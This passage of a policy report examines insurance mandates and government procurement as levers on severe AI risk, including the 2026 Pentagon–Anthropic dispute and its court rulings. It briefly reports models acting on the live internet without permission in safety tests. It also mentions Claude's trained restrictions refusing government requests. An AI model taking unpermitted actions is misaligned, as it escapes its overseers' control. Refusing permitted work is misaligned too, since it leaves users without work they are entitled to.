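A legislature could require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, which would give insurers a financial reason to ask about severe risk. But developers might then take less care, because insurers would pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, and scholars have long disagreed about how often insurers' safety demands outweigh it.

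In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to identify the conditions under which insurance reduces harm and applies them to frontier AI. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which did not fund the paper.

### From efficient care to moral hazard

Trout's model starts from an ideal world in which everyone is rational and well informed, and courts make companies pay for all the harm they do. In that world, a developer spends money on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Economists call this the efficient level of care, and insurance can't improve on it.

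Real companies fall short of it for several reasons. Some are too poor to pay for the harm they could cause. A company in a race for customers may lose sales if it stops to run more tests, and one that expects a government bailout has less to fear from a disaster. Overconfident founders may treat a very unlikely accident as impossible. Trout calls these influences distortions. A few can instead make a company take too much care, for example if it fears bankruptcy from a lawsuit more than from poor sales.

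Buying insurance introduces moral hazard, which grows with the size of the policy. The insurer can counter this by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, refusing to cover those without certain safeguards, or paying for safety research. If these measures reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it, the insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

The numbers below are invented because the paper gives none for its model. An accident would do $5 billion of damage, but the developer has only $2 billion to lose. The law may require the developer to buy insurance that pays the first $4.5 billion, leaving the developer to pay the other $500 million. The last three columns show the developer's own yearly cost, including safety spending, any premium and the damages it expects to pay.

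| Safety spending ($m a year) | Yearly chance of accident | Expected harm ($m) | Total cost to society ($m) | Developer's cost, uninsured ($m) | Developer's cost, premium matches care ($m) | Developer's cost, flat premium of $45m ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 55 |
| 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 20 | 50 | 38 | 50 | 77 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 10 | 70 | 64 | 70 | 106 |

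Spending $30 million is best for society. The uninsured developer spends only $10 million because it ignores the $3 billion of damage it could never pay for. Expected harm is $50 million a year.

Suppose the insurer can see how much care the developer takes and sets the premium equal to the claims it expects. The premium is $90 million if the developer spends nothing on safety and $18 million if it spends $30 million. The developer's cheapest choice is now to spend $30 million, and expected harm falls to $20 million. But the developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because its total cost would rise from $30 million to $50 million.

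If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it might charge them all $45 million. A developer then gets no discount for being careful and has only $500 million at stake, so it spends nothing on safety. Expected harm rises to $100 million, double the level without insurance. The insurer would lose money on the policy, but with a 2% yearly chance of an accident, it might not find out for decades.

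### Developers that can afford the damage

The largest developers are much richer than the one in the example. In 2025, Trout took $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay that much themselves, but that some start-ups probably couldn't. By 2026, Anthropic could also pay it, with about $131 billion on hand.

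A developer that could pay the full $5 billion would face the same costs as society and would choose to spend $30 million without insurance. If it had to buy the flat-premium policy, it would spend nothing.

The case for insuring rich developers therefore depends on the other distortions. Trout emphasises the race for market share, safety research that competitors can copy, and the damage that one company's accident would do to the whole industry's reputation. Trout also suspects that the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. The evidence, which is suggestive at best, includes news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. It may show that developers take too little care, but not that insurers could make them take more.

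Premiums alone would not stop competition from pushing developers to spend less on safety. If a rich developer would lose $25 million of sales to a rival while doing the $30 million of safety work, the total cost of that option would rise to $75 million. The developer would then choose the $10 million option, which costs $60 million in total. A perfectly priced policy would leave both totals unchanged. Trout accepts this and relies on insurers' other tools, mainly requiring minimum safeguards and funding research.

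The model is also limited to accidents. Deliberate misuse accounts for much of the severe risk, and insurers have more trouble reducing it because attackers adapt to defences. A policy could still cover a developer whose careless safeguards let somebody build a weapon, but the insurer would have to predict the attacker's behaviour as well as the developer's.

Studies of pollution give the model some support. In Trout's review, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made the pollution worse, but insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced those accidents. However, an insurer can inspect a storage tank much more easily than it can inspect a frontier model.

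### Insurers and nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is the closest precedent because, like frontier AI, it involves a few large companies and a small chance of catastrophe. In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, made clear who was liable, and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier.

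The insurers' pricing was surprisingly good. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running one reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Their accuracy may owe more to caution than to knowledge, since insurers usually charge extra for uncertainty. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, two years before the 1981 study, may also have affected the premiums.

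ANI insured reactor operators before Three Mile Island, but its inspections did not prevent the accident. Afterwards, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. They also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. Critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout attributes much of the decline to insurers.

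It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants and INPO sometimes needed its help. In one case, INPO forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the commission. American utilities also mostly had local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor safely, whereas frontier AI developers would be helping their competitors.

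### Fire codes and the optimists

In 2012, Ben-Shahar and Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators. Insurers collect information from thousands of customers and lose money when they misjudge a risk. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the Cato Institute's condensed version of their case, says government regulators lack this information advantage and are not paid for performance. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways insurers act as regulators, including pricing, research and work with public agencies.

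Fire safety is one of the optimists' best examples. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model safety codes. According to CSIS, state and local governments usually turn these codes into law, partly because insurers grade each community's enforcement and set prices accordingly. Insurers also have a reason to care about fire safety that a homeowner lacks, because making one house harder to burn reduces an insurer's expected losses on any neighbouring houses it covers.

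American car insurers similarly paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. But fires and car crashes are common enough for insurers to learn which precautions work, and governments made the fire codes and airbags compulsory. With severe AI risk, insurers would have to choose precautions before they had many losses to learn from.

### Cyber insurance and the sceptics

Abraham and Schwarcz replied in 2022 that competition weakens an insurer's reasons to prevent losses. An insurer may spend money making a customer safer, and a rival may then offer that customer a lower price. They accepted that specialist insurers often do better.

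A liability insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that employment insurers mostly coached companies on how to avoid discrimination lawsuits, and that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct.

The sceptics' most relevant evidence comes from cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use it to argue against relying on insurers for AI safety. According to CSIS's summary of their research, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set low security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) worry that insurers may even profit from hacking, because it increases demand for their policies.

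Some cyber insurers also supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's liability but made it harder for it to learn how to prevent the next attack.

Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. Insurers lost about $3 billion in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, but the industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims that year. This shows that insurers charged enough overall, but not that they made their customers harder to hack.

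Insurers' requirement that customers use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) is better evidence. Riedenstein credits insurers' caution with making it standard. Trout adds that insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously. CSIS, however, says cyber underwriters never acquired tools to examine their customers' internal security, though it may be describing an earlier period. Insurers can easily check whether a customer uses multi-factor authentication, but they have no comparable check for whether a developer could lose control of a model.

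### Tankers without insurance

In 2012 the United States and its European allies used financial sanctions to stop tankers carrying Iranian oil from getting insurance for spills, collisions and injuries. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so uninsured tankers could not unload there. Iran's oil exports plummeted, according to CSIS. The European Union also banned imports of Iranian oil that year, so insurance was only part of the cause. Japan got around the loss of insurance by having its government insure tankers that brought Iranian oil to Japan.

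The tanker case is evidence that insurance can be used as leverage, but not that it improves safety. Governments made the decision, and it worked because ports demanded insurance and a small group of mutual insurers covered about 90% of the world's ocean-going shipping. Frontier developers don't have to pass through anything like a port that demands insurance. A government could create an equivalent by forbidding cloud companies to rent large clusters to developers without catastrophe insurance, but that would not stop developers that own their chips.

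### A mutual for catastrophes

Trout proposes a narrow mandate for the few frontier developers. Each would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and the policy could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive owned by the developer.

Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would sell much more than $500 million of such cover to one company. The developers could instead form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could force insurers to form a pool like ANI, which would probably charge higher premiums. Either one would specialise in these risks and have no competitor to undercut it, which answers much of Abraham and Schwarcz's objection.

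Such an insurer would have more reason to consider severe risk than today's insurers do. In the earlier example of a 0.01% yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe, raising the policy limit from $50 million to $2 billion would raise the insurer's expected yearly cost from $5,000 to $200,000. That is still only 4% of the expected harm, and barely enough to employ one engineer. The premiums could be far larger. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would bring in $120–200 million a year, and a mutual could spend part of it on inspections and safety research.

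An insurance mandate would do little without liability, because liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. California's SB 53 does not supply the missing liability, since it focuses on disclosure and, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, caps financial penalties at $1 million.

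Trout prefers strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered every developer might save money by keeping safety standards low across the industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive and leave the insurer with less to gain from helping customers hide their mistakes.

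A more serious problem is that the developers would own the mutual, so its board would answer to the companies it was supposed to discipline. They might agree on weak rules because they were all in a hurry, or on rules that mostly hurt a smaller rival. Trout expects them to police each other to protect the industry's reputation, as reactor operators did, but the operators did so only after an accident. Giving a public regulator access to the inspection reports would help. The government pool would be more independent but would have less of the developers' expertise.

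### A government backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for insurers, and to hold it in reserve until there is enough data to design it well. It cites a July 2026 report from AIUC and a group of insurers and researchers that suggests three layers of coverage. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay for losses beyond that.

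The order matters because a free promise of government money creates moral hazard too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a backstop for terrorism insurance that collects money from insurers only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the backstop made American insurers less careful than those in other rich countries. With company money in the first two layers, developers and insurers would still lose a lot in a disaster. The government would probably pay for much of a catastrophe anyway, so an explicit scheme would at least let it charge for the promise in advance.

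A backstop also needs a precise trigger. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether the NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake, before settling in 2024. With AI, lawyers could argue over whether one faulty model harmed 10,000 businesses or each business misused it.

CSIS supports the backstop mainly because it wants businesses to adopt AI faster. Cheaper insurance might speed adoption without making frontier models safer, so the case for a backstop as protection against severe risk depends on what developers must do to qualify.

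### Verifiers and incident reports

Insurers may not need to judge models themselves if someone else can do it reliably. CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would test AI systems against published standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for CSIS's report.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 to license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. Developers can choose whether to take part, and a successful check will count as evidence in their favour in court. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months. The verifier would examine the developer's safety framework and report any serious weakness. This review would address severe risk much more directly than anything in an ordinary insurance application.

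The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped around for credit rating agencies that would approve their products. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These safeguards would help, but American regulators had officially recognised the main rating agencies since 1975, and banks still shopped around. A regulator could assign verifiers to developers instead.

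An incident database would be cheaper, and even Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents. CSIS proposes basing part of the database on NASA's aviation reporting system, which removes names from reports and gives people who report mistakes some protection from punishment. Under the CSIS proposal, the law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

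The most useful entries for severe risk would be near misses. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. A few hundred such reports could help an insurer decide which safeguards to demand, but not estimate the odds of a catastrophe. A report on how someone got past a model's biological safeguards would need as much secrecy as a report of a software flaw. CSIS thinks AI reports would need less, which is true of a report about a chatbot that invents a medical code.

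### Extinction, pricing and public regulation

No insurance policy can compensate for human extinction. Trout concedes this but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of the largest ones. The argument seems reasonable for measures such as containing models during tests. It is less convincing for a danger that doesn't first appear in smaller accidents, because an insurer would have little reason to look for it.

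Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that liability also stops deterring a company once the damage exceeds its assets and insurance, which can happen well short of human extinction. The article proposes punitive damages as a remedy. A court could charge a developer extra after a smaller accident if the same carelessness might have caused a disaster, so the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

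Sceptics also doubt that insurers could price severe risk. Trout replies that insurers usually price a rare danger adequately once they have noticed it, but badly before then. Before 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers have already been warned about AI. But a developer may replace its best model within months, whereas a nuclear reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so an insurer's inspection of a developer soon goes out of date.

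Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones, and suggests they could instead charge by the size of a company's operations. This would discourage developers from growing too fast but would not reward them for safety, much like the flat premium in the invented example, where expected harm doubled. Crude pricing is therefore safe only if the insurer also enforces minimum safeguards.

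The remaining worry is that politicians will treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for regulation, and that government will never develop its own expertise. Trout replies that insurance and regulation can support each other, as when car insurers lobbied for airbags. The historical cases mostly support this. Fire codes needed governments to adopt them and INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while cyber insurers, with much less regulation behind them, achieved less. A legislature that wanted to try a mandate could help keep insurance from replacing regulation by stating that a policy does not excuse a developer from any safety law, and by funding enough public inspectors to check the insurer's work.

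## Contracts, court rulings and a purchasing study: public procurement offices

A government can choose what to buy and on what terms, and it can stop buying from a supplier without showing that the supplier has broken a rule. As with an insurer, its leverage depends on how much the developer wants the deal. The hardest test of this leverage so far came in 2026, when the Pentagon used it to try to remove a developer's restrictions.

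### How a government buys an AI model

A purchase by a US federal agency usually goes through these steps:

1. The agency writes down what it needs, such as a chatbot for 5,000 staff that can handle personal data.
2. It invites bids, or places an order under an agreement that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, has already negotiated.
3. Security officials check the product. For cloud services, they do this through a programme called FedRAMP.
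4. A contracting officer, who has the authority to sign for the government, inserts the standard clauses and settles the other terms with the supplier.
5. When the contract runs out, the agency decides whether to renew it. It can usually also end the contract early for its own convenience.

Agencies often get a model through a cloud company or a defence contractor, so a clause may not bind the developer unless that firm's contract with the developer also includes it.

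The security checks can take longest. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Passing gives a developer an advantage over rivals that haven't passed, and therefore a reason to keep the customer.

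### What government business is worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or an average of up to $100 million a year. That yearly maximum is about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic announced the following February. Google received an agreement with the same ceiling. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million in one year, it would equal only about 0.05% of the more than $400 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, took in during 2025.

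Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to the government for $1 under agreements that GSA announced in August 2025. These were introductory offers, and the developers presumably hope to charge more later. But an office that pays $1 can't put pressure on a developer by threatening to stop paying.

The government's leverage extends beyond its direct contracts, because many other companies want to sell to it. Anthropic told the California court that a full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking an injunction, but the government offered no evidence against it. More than 100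 business customers had also told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

A procurement office therefore gains little leverage over a frontier developer just by ending its own purchases, but a government has much more if it can make its contractors stop buying too.

### What the rules ask of suppliers

The White House budget office sets the general policy. Two memoranda from April 2025 cover how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and buy it (M-25-22). The first requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The second directs agencies to favour American AI, avoid depending on one supplier, and stop suppliers from training on non-public government data without consent. A third memorandum, from December 2025 (M-26-04), requires large language models to be "truth-seeking"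 and ideologically neutral. It also directs agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card (a short report on how a model works and how it performed in tests).

GSA turned some of this policy into draft contract language on March 6, 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), takes its definition of American AI systems from the budget office's buying memorandum. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reports that the draft covered where AI comes from, who owns the results, how suppliers use data and how they manage changes to their products. The draft would also have overridden a supplier's own terms, even those the government had already accepted. Those terms include usage policies that forbid certain applications, so the clause could have overridden a developer's safety restrictions.

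Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a narrower version of the clause on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes changes that favour contractors, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends the contract. The new version focuses on government data that passes through large language models, though Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that it also includes requirements on intellectual property and "ethical" AI development. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins advised contractors on it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

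The main requirements in these documents concern data, bias, ownership and American supply. Some developers include test results on biological weapons in their model cards, so an agency may receive them, but the budget office wants the cards as evidence about accuracy and neutrality. FedRAMP, which protects the agency's information from hackers, doesn't examine how the model could help a hacker.

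The closest thing to a severe-risk requirement is in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, in which Congress told the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering model weights, and to write them into its contracts. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting the weights would make one route to severe harm less likely. The standards would not reduce the risk from a dangerous model that its rightful owner controls.

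The European Union addresses severe AI risk in the AI Act, while its model contractual clauses for public buyers cover the system in use, such as software that ranks applicants for housing. The clauses, updated in 2025, are optional and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version covers risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight and cyber security. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models, whoever the customer is. A European procurement office can therefore ask for proof that the developer has complied, without needing expertise in severe risk, whereas an American office has no equivalent federal law to rely on.

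### "All lawful uses"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI selects and attacks targets by itself.

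In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons and on data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with such data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

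On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon would not give a supplier a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

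Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The United States had previously given this label only to companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

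Agencies obeyed at once. GSA removed Claude from its AI service that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise the model. The Treasury and the State Department soon followed.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on March 9. Slight differences in how the laws define the risk turned out to matter.

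| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might sabotage or manipulate the system | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from its information technology, including through subcontractors |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
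| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

Early rulings also went in opposite directions. In March the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first law. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges interfering with military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed its designation in early June and kept it.

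### The government's reasons

The Pentagon argued that a military can't depend on a tool if the supplier decides what it may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

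In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted the main part of this argument. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority reasoned that after the disagreement about the military operation, the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed. It also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority also thought the Pentagon had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

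Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer agrees that courts should review national security decisions, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

### Anthropic's reasons

Lin found that the Pentagon had almost no evidence for its technical fears. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military's systems, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what users type. The two usage restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner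 workings are hidden.

In one incident that the government cited, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The government also acted in ways that didn't fit its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a danger. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber security. Lin concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the designation, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business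 with the company.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, thought the second law was meant for hostile states, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

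The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude for weapons. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The argument is a much weaker reason for the wider ban, which only Lin ruled on and which would stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

### Where the case stands

Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban and the order to all agencies, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The designation under the second law still stands. Michael said on September 3 that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026), and three weeks later the appeals court agreed with him about the Pentagon's own systems.

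On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small.

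### What the Pentagon's leverage achieved

The Pentagon failed to change Anthropic's conduct, so it had to replace Claude. Constantin reports that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September, more than six months after Hegseth's order.

The effect on other companies may be larger. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as talks with Anthropic collapsed. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes. A developer that privately shares Anthropic's worries now knows the possible consequences of objecting. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions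 could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The dispute overlaps only partly with severe risk. An unreliable autonomous weapon could kill many people, but neither side was arguing about whether Claude could escape its developer's control. The Pentagon was paying close attention to AI, but its worry about the model's behavior was that it would refuse an order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority opinion on "overly constrained AI models" shutting down and causing operations to fail.

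A presidential memo in June turned this attitude into a general rule. It barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. Commanders need their software to keep working, but a developer that discovers a deployed model can be tricked into helping with a cyberattack may now have to wait for permission to fix it. The memo would be safer if it had a fast procedure for such cases.

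European governments would find it harder to have the same dispute. As Constantin notes, the AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence, so a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

### Green buildings in California

The Pentagon case is one dramatic conflict. Looking at a less political product helps show whether ordinary purchasing standards change what suppliers do.

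In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that had promised to make their own new buildings green. These policies usually relied on LEED, a private standard that awards points for features such as efficient heating and uses outside reviewers to check the claims on paper. The policies didn't apply to private developers, but Simcoe and Toffel asked whether developers in those cities also built to the LEED standard more often.

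A city with many environmentalists is likely to have both a green purchasing policy and green private buildings, so simply comparing cities with and without a policy would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched each city that had a policy with similar cities that didn't, and followed them over time. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on differences in policy unrelated to local demand for green buildings.

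The purchasing study found that private developers adopted LEED, a green building standard, more in cities with a green purchasing policy, and that more local building professionals acquired expertise in it. The likely explanation is a coordination problem, in which architects won't study a standard that no client wants, and clients won't ask for it until local architects understand it. A city that orders a green library and fire station gives architects a reason to learn the standard, and private clients can then hire them.

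The LEED study is good evidence that public buyers can spread a standard well beyond their own purchases, though it measured use of the standard, not energy saved. The spread also depended on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. LEED already existed, outsiders checked compliance, and a city council is a major client for a local architect. No comparable standard exists for severe AI risk, and the US government is a minor client of Google.

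The coordination argument might still apply to the firms that test AI models. If every agency required an outside test for dangerous abilities, more testers would have a reason to hire experts and develop methods, and banks or hospitals could then ask for the same test. Creating this market would take the government much less money than influencing a developer.

### Cyber security clauses

Cyber security is a closer comparison to AI, and the record there is less encouraging. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow a government standard with 110 security requirements. At first the Pentagon mostly accepted contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put in place basic required protections, such as strong passwords and multi-factor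 authentication.

The Pentagon responded with a certification scheme, CMMC, which it began adding to contracts in November 2025. Many contractors that handle sensitive information will need an outside assessor to confirm that they meet the standard. The scheme took effect about eight years after the clause, and it is too early to say how much it has improved security.

Since 2014 the UK government has required suppliers for certain contracts to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. Some of that gap surely exists because careful firms are more likely to get certified and would have had fewer incidents anyway, but this probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

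These cases suggest that a purchasing requirement works best if it is short and someone other than the supplier checks compliance. The Pentagon already evaluates each new version of Claude before using it, and presumably does the same with other models, so it could add tests for dangerous abilities to those evaluations. The tests would cover only the version that the developer sells to the military, and would miss a more capable model that the developer uses internally.

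### Who writes the clause

Contracting officers rarely decide these terms. Under GSA's March draft, the contracting officer "must insert" the clause, and Hegseth's January order left Pentagon officers no choice about "any lawful use". An officer who thought Anthropic's two restrictions were sensible could not have kept them. Officers have some discretion in scoring bids and could give extra points to a supplier with good safety tests. But a superior could reverse this, and the officer would have to explain to the losing bidder why, for example, a biological weapons test was relevant to a contract for summarising pension letters.

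As with export licences, the people to brief are those who write the terms: the budget office, GSA's policy staff, the Pentagon's leaders and the congressional committees that draft the yearly defence act. They can be persuaded, at least by suppliers, who got GSA to rewrite its clause in a little over three months. Safety advocates could use the same consultations, though some officials will probably see a safety condition as another attempt to constrain the military.

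A modest first request would be a clause requiring developers to send the government what they already have to produce under California's SB 53. It could ask for their catastrophic-risk framework with each bid and a copy of each incident report. This would add little work for developers, and agencies would learn about failures in models they were using. The clause should also name a person to read the reports, so they don't end up in a general mailbox, as OpenAI's warning to Australia did.

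## Field experiments on auditors, company-formation agents and mayors

Licence records and court files show what an organisation did, but seldom what it would have done if somebody had briefed it, reminded it of the law or changed how it was paid. Field experiments can show this, because researchers randomly choose which people get a new treatment during their ordinary work and compare them with the rest. The three main experiments described here involved pollution auditors in India, company-formation agents in many countries, and mayors in Brazil, and none concerned AI. A smaller experiment on American state legislators did concern AI, but it measured only whether they clicked on links and signed up for a webinar.

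### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

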